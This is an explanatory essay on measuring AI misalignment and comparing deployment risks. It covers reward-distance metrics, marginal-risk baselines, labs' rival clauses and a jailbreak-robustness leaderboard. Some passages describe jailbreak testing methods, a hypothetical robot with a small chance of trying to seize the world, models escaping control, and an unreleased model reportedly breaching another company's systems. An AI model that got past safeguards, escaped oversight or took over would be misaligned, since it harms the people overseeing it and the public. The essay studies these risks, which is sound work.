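Their first result is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute that the objective omits ends up at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it a little, spend the freed resources on an attribute that the objective includes, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

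This might be harmless if the floors are high. The main theorem says when it isn't. Suppose that moving the world far enough in any direction always leads to a state that is either impossible or bad for the person. Then for any level of misery you care to name, there is a floor low enough that the robot eventually takes the person below that level. (The condition is necessary as well as sufficient.)

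Their example is a website that recommends content, whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Overall value is the sum of the four, and limited attention restricts the sum of their squares to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder and more costly, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers tell the system to maximise revenue and engagement.

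For example, revenue and engagement might start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the system shifts attention towards revenue and engagement, the total rises to its maximum of 20, when all four are at 5. But the system keeps going until revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 each and the other two are at 0, for a total of 14.1. The designers end up worse off than when they started, although everything seemed to be improving at first.

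The theorem applies whether an objective omits one attribute out of a hundred or ninety-nine. The first objective is far closer to the person's values, judging by how many attributes it includes, but it leads to the same result if the omitted attribute can fall far enough. No real system optimises as relentlessly as the robot, so the theorem is a warning about a tendency rather than a forecast of what real systems will do.

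Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that an incomplete objective can be safe under other arrangements. If the robot can hold every omitted attribute at its starting level, a suitably chosen objective rises only when the person benefits. This is hard to arrange because the list of omitted attributes is presumably long and unknown. The person could instead revise the objective at regular intervals so that it always covers the attributes she currently cares about most. This works if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often she steps in. If the robot would destroy a great deal of something she values for a tiny gain elsewhere, her only safe move is to switch it off immediately. In their model, combining revisions with limits on side effects leads to the best state. The objective's closeness to human values is therefore a poor measure of safety unless one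 also knows who can interrupt the robot, how often, and how fast it works.

### Building a distance that tracks harm

An objective can also include everything and get one thing wrong. Suppose three possible outcomes have true values of 1, 0.9 and −100, and an AI's objective assigns them 1, 0.9 and 1.1. Two of the three values are exactly right, so the objective does fairly well by a count of correct values. But the AI chooses the third outcome, which its objective rates highest, and gets −100 instead of the 1 it could have had, a loss of 101.

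The straight-line distance between the two lists of numbers is 101.1, which seems suitably large, but a harmless objective can be almost as far away. An AI whose objective doubles all the true values, to 2, 1.8 and −200, would make every choice correctly, yet its objective is at a distance of 100.0 from the true values.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) set out to find a better measure in *STARC*. They work with reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns to earn as much reward as it can. A reward function assigns a number to each step the AI might take, and a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Each reward function ranks policies by their expected total reward. Two reward functions that look quite different may rank all policies in the same order, in which case it doesn't matter which one the AI uses.

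Two members of the team, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, had already proved that this happens exactly when the two differ by some combination of three changes. The first multiplies every reward by the same positive number. The second, called potential shaping, adds bonuses for reaching certain states and takes them back when the AI leaves, adjusted for any discount on later rewards. The third redistributes reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average, for example by replacing a guaranteed reward of 1 with a coin toss for 2 or nothing.

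The STARC method (short for "standardised reward comparison") removes these differences before measuring anything. It has three steps, which the example of the three outcomes illustrates:

1. Canonicalise: replace each reward function with a standard version, free of shaping and redistribution. In this simple case, that means subtracting the average. The true values become 33.7, 33.6 and −67.3, and the AI's become 0, −0.1 and 0.1.
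2. Normalise: divide each list by its overall size, so that scale no longer matters. The results are about 0.41, 0.41 and −0.82 for the truth, and 0, −0.71 and 0.71 for the AI.
3. Measure: take the distance between the results. It is 1.93, or 0.97 after halving to give a scale from 0 to 1.

A distance of 1, the maximum, would mean exactly opposite values. The objective that was right about two of the three outcomes is nearly that far away, and the one that doubled every value is at distance 0.

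For such a distance to be useful, it should limit the harm from using the wrong objective. Let R₁ be the true reward function and R₂ the AI's, and let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the total reward each of them expects from policy π. Suppose the AI switches from policy π₁ to a policy π₂ that R₂ ranks at least as high. The regret is the true reward lost in the switch, J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂). Skalse and colleagues call a distance d sound if there is a constant U such that, for every such switch,

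J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂).

The term in brackets is the gap in J₁ between the best and worst policies. A distance is sound if a small distance guarantees a small loss, as a share of that gap. It is complete if there is a constant L such that some switch always loses at least L × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂), so a large distance guarantees that some switch causes a large loss, again as a share of the gap. All STARC distances are both sound and complete, and any other distance with both properties agrees with them to within constant factors.

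EPIC ("equivalent-policy invariant comparison"), an earlier measure that Adam Gleave and colleagues proposed in 2020, has neither property. It removes differences in shaping and scale, then computes the distance √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two reward functions. Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC can give a positive distance between reward functions that rank all policies identically, so it isn't complete. EPIC does limit regret, but the limit is a multiple of the size of the numbers in the true reward function. Those numbers may be very large even when the best and worst policies differ by only 10 points. A loss of 9 points would then be severe, but the limit would not rule it out, so EPIC isn't sound.

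Under STARC, the distance between two reward functions is zero if and only if they rank all policies the same way, because the first two steps remove exactly the differences that don't affect the ranking. Two reward functions with the same best policy can still be a nonzero distance apart if they rank worse policies differently.

A STARC measure also tracked regret better than EPIC when Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.856 for the STARC measure and 0.778 for EPIC. In a second experiment, with a simulated robot arm, they had to estimate the distances from samples. The estimated distance between the true reward function and an equivalent one was about 0.90 instead of 0, on a scale where exact opposites are 2 apart. The estimates still ranked the four alternatives they tried in the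 right order.

But STARC needs the true reward function as an input. Researchers can supply one in a simulation because they wrote it, so the method is useful for testing ways of teaching objectives to AI systems. Companies don't have a reward function for everything people value, so they can't calculate how far their chatbots are from one. Anyone who wants to keep misalignment within acceptable limits, as van Lier and colleagues propose, needs another way to measure it.

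A developer could try to infer the true reward function from people's behaviour, a technique known as inverse reinforcement learning. This requires a model of how people's behaviour reflects what they want. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that if the model is even slightly wrong about how much less people value later rewards, or about how actions change the environment, no standard method can guarantee a STARC distance below 0.5 between the inferred reward function and the true one. These are worst cases, and some mistakes are harmless, such as misjudging how consistently people choose what they prefer. Skalse and Abate's longer paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), also cites experiments in which better models of behaviour reduced the error. Even so,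 a developer who used an inferred reward function as the ideal could be carefully measuring distance from the wrong reward function.

### Near misses

Some people who study extreme suffering, including the writer Brian Tomasik, have argued that an AI with slightly wrong values could be worse than one with completely alien values. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips might kill everyone, but it would have little interest in minds and might leave a universe in which nobody suffers. An AI with almost human values would care about minds and might create many of them. If it got one important detail wrong, such as treating pain as good, their lives could be terrible.

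Whether this AI's values are only "slightly" wrong depends on how one measures them. A flipped sign is a tiny change to a program, but if it reverses the whole reward function, the STARC distance is 1, the largest possible. Two unrelated reward functions are only about 0.71 apart. The near miss is therefore further from human values than the paperclip maker when distance is measured by what each AI would choose. This removes the paradox, but the danger remains because a programmer can still cause the reversal with a small mistake.

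A small STARC distance isn't completely reassuring either, because it limits the loss only as a share of the gap between best and worst. In the earlier example, the outcomes are worth 1, 0.9 and −100. If an AI's objective values them at 1, 0.9 and −0.5, the distance is only 0.03. But the AI would give up a certain 0.9 for a gamble with a 95% chance of the first outcome and a 5% chance of the third. The gamble is actually worth about −4, so the AI's choice loses about 5, which is a twentieth of the full range and fifty times the difference between the two good outcomes. If the worst possible future is bad enough, an AI with very similar values could still cause a catastrophe.

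The argument has weaknesses. Few errors would produce an AI that cares about minds but treats them badly, and many would just make the future duller or emptier. An alien AI could also cause suffering as a means to another goal, for instance by experimenting on minds to predict their behavior.

Whether people should avoid trying to give AI human values is also a separate question. Suppose a success is worth 1, an alien AI 0 and a near miss −100. Trying is worthwhile only if success is more than 100 times as likely as a near miss. But someone who thinks human extinction is a catastrophe in itself might put the alien AI at −50, and then success only has to be about as likely as a near miss. So the answer depends heavily on how much worse extreme suffering is than extinction, and on probabilities that nobody knows how to estimate.

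A less exotic version matters more for deployment. *Risks from Approximate Value Learning*, an online post, describes a hypothetical robot that has learned human values well enough to fold towels but has a one in 100 million chance each second of deciding to take over the world. It would have about a 73% chance of passing a year of continuous safety tests, and would make its attempt after about three years on average. A robot that had learned human values much more crudely might never have been able to fold towels, so nobody would have sold it.

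## Listing the options and choosing a baseline

A company that has given up on measuring its options against an ideal can still compare them with one another, or with a situation people already live with. Either way, it has to say exactly what it is comparing.

### Writing down an option

A driverless car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may be dangerous on city streets or in snow, so its safety depends on its operational design domain. Khlaaf applies this idea to AI and draws a comparison with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements and have no procedure for approving a "generic" aircraft.

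The definition of risk in *CENTRY* shows why a model has no risk level by itself. Let p(ω) be the probability of an outcome ω over some period, and h(ω) the harm it would do. The risk is the expected harm,

R = Σ p(ω) × h(ω),

where the sum runs over all the outcomes. The probabilities depend on who uses the model and on what stands between its mistakes and the world. Suppose one coding model deletes the wrong file in one task out of 1,000, and another does so in one out of 10,000. A company runs the clumsier model on files with good backups, so that it can restore 99% of what it loses, and runs the more careful model on files with no backup. The clumsier model then destroys a file for good in one task out of 100,000, and the careful one in one out of 10,000. The worse model belongs to the safer option.

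A description of an option should let an outsider tell whether a given deployment matches it. It should cover at least seven things:

- Model: the exact version, and the tools it can use.
- Permitted uses: Khlaaf wants a separate risk assessment for each, because the same fault can do different harm in a hospital and in a newsroom.
- Access: who can use the model, and who could get hold of it through theft or carelessness.
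- Safeguards: which requests and answers the company blocks, and for whom. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for trusted users who are exempt from some of its filters, so one model can be two options at once.
- Monitoring: how much the company can see of what people do with the model, and how fast it can react.
- Duration: how long the description stays accurate. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, recommend new tests after any material change to the training data, the training methods, the architecture, the tools or the form of release.
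- Reversibility: what the company can take back if it turns out to be wrong.

Khlaaf also offers a way to find harms that such a description would hide. Assessors go through five categories: the field of application, the people involved, the part of the system where a problem could start, protected characteristics such as race or disability, and the assets at stake. For each combination, they ask what could go wrong. In one of her examples, the combination is healthcare, end users, training data and race, and the harm is that a skin-cancer classifier misses cancers on darker skin because its training data contained too few examples of them. An assessor who had written only "skin-cancer classifier, for patients" might have missed this harm.

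### Anthropic's options in the spring of 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, faced a choice of this kind in 2026. In April it had a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was far better at hacking than earlier ones. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. The research group Epoch AI later concluded in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use. According to the company's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the model's safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model.

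| | Project Glasswing (April) | General release (June) |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Fable 5 |
| Permitted uses | Securing software | General use |
| Access | Selected organisations | The public |
| Main safeguard | The choice of organisations | A weaker model answers some requests |
| An attacker's likely way in | Stealing an organisation's access | Disguising a request so that the stronger model answers it |
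| What Anthropic can take back | Future access, but not an attack that has already happened | The same |

Anthropic had at least two other options in April. It could have kept Mythos Preview in-house or released it to everyone without special safeguards. The unguarded release was probably riskier than Glasswing, because attackers would have gotten the model on the same day as defenders. Keeping the model in-house would have exposed fewer people to it at first, but it would have left flaws in place that attackers could exploit with the next strong model, whoever built it.

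Glasswing and the June release are harder to compare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 organisations each have a 1% chance a year of letting an attacker use their access. Anthropic should then expect 0.5 such intrusions a year. Suppose also that 2,000 people a year seriously try to use the June release for an attack. If its safeguards miss one attempt in 1,000, two succeed and Glasswing is safer, but if they miss one in 10,000, only 0.2 succeed and the June release is safer. Ranking the two therefore requires a good estimate of that failure rate.

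The feasible set also changes over time. A company can't release a model with a safeguard until the safeguard works, so the June option may not have existed in April. The April option could also make the June one safer, because members of the public could no longer exploit the flaws that the selected organisations had fixed. An assessor should therefore list sequences as options too, such as "restricted access for two months, then general release".

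The Chinese company Z.AI, which wrote the open-weight framework with the research organisation Concordia AI, used a similar sequence for its model GLM-5.3. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then offered broader access through its own service, and published the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) only after it had finished its safety evaluations. A company that keeps its model closed can still open it later, and can withdraw it if its safeguards fail, as Anthropic can with Fable 5. Z.AI can't withdraw weights that others have already downloaded. This is a good reason to try the reversible option first, even when the two look equally risky today.

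### Four baselines and four verdicts

A company about to release a model usually wants to know whether the release would make things worse. To answer that, it has to choose a baseline, the situation it compares the release with. If R(x) is the expected harm under option x and R(b) is the expected harm under the baseline, the marginal risk of x is R(x) − R(b).

The choice of baseline doesn't affect how options rank, provided every option is compared with the same one. The baseline cancels, as the ideal did, because R(x) − R(b) is less than R(y) − R(b) exactly when R(x) is less than R(y). But changing the baseline can easily change whether a single option counts as raising or lowering risk.

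Suppose a company has built a night-time chatbot that answers questions about medicines, and its bad answers harm 6 people per 10,000 questions.

| Baseline | People harmed per 10,000 questions | Marginal risk of the new chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| No deployment: people wait until morning | 10 | −4 |
| AI already available: a rival's chatbot | 4 | +2 |
| Human performance: nurses on the telephone | 5 | +1 |
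| The company's previous model | 8 | −2 |

The company can truthfully advertise its chatbot as safer than nothing and safer than its predecessor, even though a critic can truthfully call it more dangerous than a nurse and a competing chatbot.

To estimate the effect of the release, the company has to estimate what people would do without it. If 60% of them would use the rival's chatbot and the rest would wait, 6.4 people would come to harm (0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 10), so the release slightly reduces harm. If 80% would use the rival's chatbot, the figure is 5.2, so the release increases harm. The company might find the rival's error rate on a public safety leaderboard, but would have to check that it applies to the same kind of question. The nurses matter only if somebody would actually employ them. For a hospital that could, a nurse-staffed telephone line is in the feasible set and belongs in the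 ranking.

For deliberate misuse, analysts often start from a world without AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends breaking a scenario such as a cyberattack into steps and estimating the numbers for each step as if large language models didn't exist. Analysts take these numbers from historical frequencies, case studies, incident reports and experts. They then repeat the estimates for attackers who have a model, and the difference is the marginal risk. The method applies only awkwardly to an AI that escapes human control, because a world without AI has no such events.

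*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. If heart attacks kill 100,000 people a year in some country and sharks kill one, the first increase is 5,000 extra deaths a year and the second is one extra death every 20 years. A percentage shows the size of an increase only if the baseline figure is also given.

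### Human performance and the driverless car

The best-known argument for a human baseline comes from driverless cars. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a study for the American research institute RAND, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves asked how good the cars should be before people can use them. One policy would allow them as soon as they were 10% safer than the average human driver. Two stricter policies would wait until they were 75% or 90% safer. Kalra and Groves compared road deaths under these policies in hundreds of possible futures. In the long run, waiting for much safer cars didn't reduce deaths in any of these futures. At best the totals were similar, and at worst waiting led to more than half a million extra deaths.

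The baseline for a self-driving car is human driving, because that is what continues if a regulator rejects the car. In a country with 40,000 road deaths a year, replacing every car with one that is 10% safer than a human driver would reduce deaths to 36,000. That is far worse than an ideal car that never crashes, but rejecting the car for that reason would leave deaths at 40,000.

Driverless cars have since done much better than 10%. Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for the driverless taxi company Waymo, studied 56.7 million miles that its cars had driven with no human driver. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, the cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse. The distance was too short to show whether they also cause fewer deaths. There is about one death for every 80 million miles driven on American roads, so human drivers would probably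 have caused no more than one in the miles studied.

"Human performance" in driving can mean several things. The average across all drivers includes drunk drivers, teenagers and people in old cars without modern brakes. A sober adult in a new car is a harder standard to beat, and a passenger who would otherwise have taken a taxi with a careful driver might reasonably care more about that standard. AI researchers often choose their human baseline less carefully. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, argue that many comparisons between people and models are not rigorous or transparent enough to mean much, and offer a checklist for reporting them.

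Often nobody knows how well people did the work that an AI would take over. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma et al., 2025) points out that organisations consider many long-standing processes safe merely by convention. The right answers may arrive years later or never, and checking them may cost too much. For example, a bank that replaces its loan officers with a model can't see whether the applicants the officers turned down would have repaid. *MARIA* proposes a framework for comparing the risks of the old and new processes without knowing the right answers.

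Human baselines also work unusually well for driving, because crashes are common, the police record them, and most kill only a few people. A general-purpose model may do its worst damage through an event that has never happened before. Its copies may also make the same mistake at the same time, since they share the same faults, while human drivers mostly make mistakes independently. Two systems with the same average harm could therefore differ greatly in their chance of causing a disaster.

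### Open-weight models

Marginal risk is especially important in arguments about open-weight models, which anyone can download, alter and run on their own machines. Tse and colleagues recommend comparing each new open-weight model with the tools and models people already have. If it only offers capabilities that are cheap and easy to get elsewhere, they consider the added risk minimal. They would require the most intensive testing, outside audits and continued monitoring for an open model that outperforms the best closed ones, and only lighter checks for one that is far behind.

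OpenAI made such a comparison before it released the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. Because outsiders can alter an open model, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tested both the ordinary version and versions they had made as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They compared the results with those of OpenAI's closed model o3 and the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3.

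The altered gpt-oss was weaker than o3 overall. On OpenAI's biology tests, it beat o3 on one, by a single point, and lost on the rest. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High" capability, the level at which a model could, for instance, give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat. In outside tests with the non-profit SecureBio, the altered gpt-oss did about as well as o3, and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

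The altered model was generally the most capable open model in biology, though often by a small margin. On a new test of troubleshooting laboratory work, even the ordinary version was clearly ahead of the other open models. But on most biology tests, some other open model scored at or near the level of the ordinary version without browsing. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss added minimal marginal risk in biology, though it might add a small amount of new capability. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and agreed that even the altered model had not reached High capability.

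Wallace and colleagues did not alter the rival models in the same way or give them the same tools, so they underestimated the worst those models could do. This error makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was, which if anything strengthens their verdict.

The comparison with o3 is less reassuring. OpenAI runs o3 on its own servers, where it can block requests, ban users and switch the model off. It can't do any of this with a copy of gpt-oss on someone else's computer. Wallace and colleagues partly allowed for the difference by testing a version of o3 that doesn't refuse requests, to estimate what an attacker might get by bypassing the safeguards. But a lower score for gpt-oss shows only that it is less capable, not that releasing it is less risky. Tse and colleagues argue that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because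 more people can modify it and nobody can monitor them all.

Once OpenAI had released gpt-oss, the next developer could use it as a baseline for judging its own model. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that comparing each open release with the last would be a "slippery slope", and that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in risk.

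### How relative standards drift

If the test allows each release to be 10% riskier than the one before, every release can pass while the risk grows to 1.1ⁿ times the starting level after n releases. That is 2.6 times the starting level after ten releases and 6.7 times after twenty.

Even a rule that allows no increase can permit the same growth if the company's tests can't detect differences smaller than 10%, as with the thousand cups of coffee.

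American medical-device regulation has used a relative standard since 1976. Under the 510(k) procedure, a manufacturer can sell a new device by showing "substantial equivalence" to one that is already legally on the market. The two must have the same purpose, and any technical differences must not raise new kinds of safety question or make the new device less safe or effective. The older device may itself have qualified the same way. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, traced one artificial hip, which its manufacturer recalled in 2010, back through 95 devices and more than five decades. Surgeons had abandoned some of those earlier devices because they failed too often.

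The comparison with AI is inexact. A regulator checks each claim of equivalence for a medical device, while AI developers mostly check their own. Device makers also have to match a predecessor in purpose and design, whereas a new AI model is often valuable because it can do things the old one couldn't. A chain of AI comparisons could therefore move further from its starting point in fewer steps.

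A relative standard need not drift, though. European transport regulation uses a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes it as requiring that a new system introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. Whether a relative standard drifts depends on which earlier system is the baseline. If no release may be more than 10% riskier than the safest earlier one, then no release can ever be more than 10% riskier than the first. Drift comes from comparing each release with the latest one or, worse, with the most dangerous one on the market.

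### When a rival releases a riskier model

Several AI companies have allowed themselves to do roughly that. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) examined the safety frameworks that thirteen organisations had published by October 2025. At least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

OpenAI's clause is the most detailed. The company's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) forbids it to deploy a model with High capability until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. However, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of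 severe harm, and still keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism.

It may not last, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI was still applying the existing version on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra was the first to reach the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

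Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework lets the company relax its recommended security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker protection. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* marks it down for allowing comparisons with competitors to justify deployment without specifying a method. Meta's February 2025 framework counts a model as critical only if a catastrophe would not occur "without this particular model". Read literally, this means that if two companies release equally dangerous models, neither is critical, since the catastrophe could happen with the other one. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the rule in practice.

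Anthropic used to have a clause like OpenAI's. Under its policy until early 2026, it might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It also promised to press the American government for regulation in that case. The policy that took effect in February 2026 goes further by separating what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it can't commit to the latter unilaterally. Its original policy had committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts.

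Anthropic's defence is that the public cares about the total risk from all developers. If a careful company stopped to build better safeguards while careless ones carried on, the careless ones would lead development, and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. A simpler argument is that if a terrorist can already get a recipe from one chatbot, a second company may achieve little by refusing to provide it, and might prevent more harm by spending its money elsewhere.

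Williams and colleagues find the simpler argument reasonable on its face, but show that it assumes the terrorist knows the more dangerous model exists and can easily switch to it. It also assumes that the two models aren't more useful together than either is alone. Even if these assumptions hold, the argument covers only misuse. If a chatbot sometimes gives bad medical advice or encourages suicide, a second such chatbot exposes more people to the danger, whatever the first is doing. And if each of two models has an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one does is nearly 2%.

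The company also has to show that the rival is more dangerous. It can rarely see all of a competitor's safeguards, and it has a commercial motive for thinking poorly of them. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the rival helps a little, because if every company had the same clause, no two could keep undercutting each other's safeguards. But a single careless company could still lead all the others to lower their safeguards to just above its own level.

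Even a correct calculation of marginal risk can perversely make recklessness look most excusable when everybody else is reckless. A comment on the online post *Marginal risk is BS* gives the example of three developers, each independently 80% likely to cause a disaster. Two of them together create a 96% chance of disaster, and the third raises it to 99.2%, so the third's marginal risk is only 3.2 percentage points. The same conduct would add 80 points if the other two were perfectly safe. Each of the three can therefore excuse itself by pointing to the other two. Williams and colleagues describe a similar problem in law, in which a worker develops cancer after working in five asbestos mines, any two of which would have been enough to cause it. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but some legal systems would hold all of the operators liable.

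Biologists sometimes reason the same way, treating work on a virus as less worrying if several laboratories already handle it. But Williams and colleagues note that those laboratories operate under strict regulation, which limits how careless they can be. They find it hard to imagine an aircraft manufacturer persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor's planes had killed more people.

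### Fixing the baseline

The most direct remedy is a fixed baseline. One danger threshold in Anthropic's current policy concerns models that could replace the rare experts a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. A footnote explains "otherwise" as a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023. Models released in 2026 and 2027 would both be compared with that world, so a series of small increases would eventually show up.

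A fixed baseline gets harder to use each year. Researchers can no longer observe the world of 2023, and they have difficulty recruiting a control group of people who have learned nothing from newer models. The world also changes for reasons unrelated to the release. If hospitals get better at detecting outbreaks, for example, the same model might do less harm than it would have in 2023.

More importantly, a fixed baseline doesn't measure the effect of today's decision. Suppose the expected harm from a type of attack was 100 in 2023 and is 250 now, and that a new release would raise it to 255. Expected harm would then be 155 higher than in 2023, but refusing the release would prevent only 5 of that. A developer who reported only the 5 would hide how much the harm had grown since 2023, while reporting only the 155 would greatly exaggerate what refusing the release could achieve.

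It makes sense to report both. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers are inconsistent about which kind of baseline they use. It recommends that they state the baseline each time, disclose more about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce total risk before it becomes unacceptable. Anthropic now publishes regular Risk Reports meant to assess the overall level of risk. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz describes their aim as full candour, including about models that are dangerous in absolute terms but add little to the risk from models rivals have already released.

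Companies can also reverse a rival clause, so that they take more precautions when their competitors are cautious. Anthropic's policy, for example, includes commitments that apply when the company can be confident that other relevant developers are following its recommendations for the industry. Such a clause does nothing to restrain a competitor that takes no precautions. Any comparison is too weak for that case, and somebody has to set an absolute limit.

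## Gathering evidence that makes options comparable

Once a company has listed its options and chosen a baseline, it needs evidence about how much harm each option is likely to do. Most of that evidence comes from tests, and it's easy to test two options in a way that favors one of them.

### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose a landlord wants to know which of two front-door locks is safer. A locksmith picks lock A open in ten minutes. She leaves off the bolt that comes with lock B, attacks the lock with a drill, and gives up after two minutes. She tries each lock only once. The landlord still knows very little about which lock to buy.

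A fair comparison of AI deployments needs four things:

- Same tests: both options face the same tasks, and the same people or software grade the results.
- Same effort: testers spend as much time, money and ingenuity on one option as on the other.
- Same safeguards as in deployment: each option runs with the filters, monitoring and permissions it will have in use.
- Reported uncertainty: testers publish the number of trials, a margin of error and how often their grading is wrong.

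OpenAI and Anthropic fell short of this when they tested each other's models in the summer of 2025. Each company ran its internal tests on the other's public models, as OpenAI explains. The safety filters were relaxed, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*, so neither company tested quite what the other's customers used. Anthropic also admitted its setup might have disadvantaged OpenAI's models, especially on tasks with external tools (The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*).

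The choice of measure mattered too. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 refused to answer up to 70% of the questions they were unsure about, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more often and gave more false answers. The Claude models would rank well if false statements were counted and poorly if useful answers were.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, came much closer to a fair comparison in July 2026. It measured how well four companies' main models withstand jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. The researchers prepared 1,500 attacks from largely public techniques and 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Software assembled 1,000 of the attacks at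 random, and an experienced tester put together the other 500.

Trying every attack with every request on four models would have taken more than two million prompts, so the team worked in rounds. It first tried each attack on eight requests per area, then tried the successful ones on 24 more, and finally tried those that passed both rounds on all 72. An attack that worked on at least 75% of an area's requests in the last round counted as a "universal jailbreak".

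| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

Timm and colleagues report 95% intervals for their counts of universal jailbreaks. For the random attacks, the intervals are about 50 to 80 per thousand for Grok, 11 to 28 for Gemini, and 0 to 4 for both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. These three ranges don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain why Grok ranks below Gemini or why Gemini ranks below the other two. But the test doesn't rank Claude Fable 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol, because a model with a true rate of three per thousand could score zero, the same as a model with no universal jailbreaks.

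The ranking also stays about the same under different methods. Random and expert attacks exposed nearly the same weak areas in Grok and Gemini (rank correlation 0.93), and other ways of estimating the cost changed the dollar figures but not the ranking.

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes the conditions as identical, and they nearly were. In the first round, the two strongest models ran at a medium reasoning setting and the other two at a high one. The limits on answer length also differed, although this may have cut off fewer than 0.1% of answers. These differences would matter if the results were close, but they can hardly explain a gap of more than a hundredfold.

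The grading is a bigger worry. An AI model graded the answers, and people checked 600 of its verdicts. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes. If the misses are spread evenly, an attack that works on 95% of requests will seem to work on about 73% and won't count as universal. The miss rate was similar for Gemini 3.1 Pro and an earlier Grok, so it probably doesn't affect their order. But the checkers found hardly any real successes among 200 answers from earlier Claude and GPT models, so the miss rate for those models is unknown, and the zeros are a little less certain than they look.

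The test also covers only part of what "safer" means. Timm and colleagues sent chat messages through the companies' programming interfaces. They did not test the models as agents, which carry out tasks on their own, or try attacks that adapt to a model's replies. They also didn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate, and a model that knows less does less damage when its safeguards fail. The results are strong evidence that Claude Fable 5 resists known jailbreaks in chat better than Grok 4.5, but calling it the safer deployment also requires evidence about the other harms.

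A total can also hide changes in opposite directions. In biology, expert attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but in the other four areas Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more.

### Gray Swan's tracker

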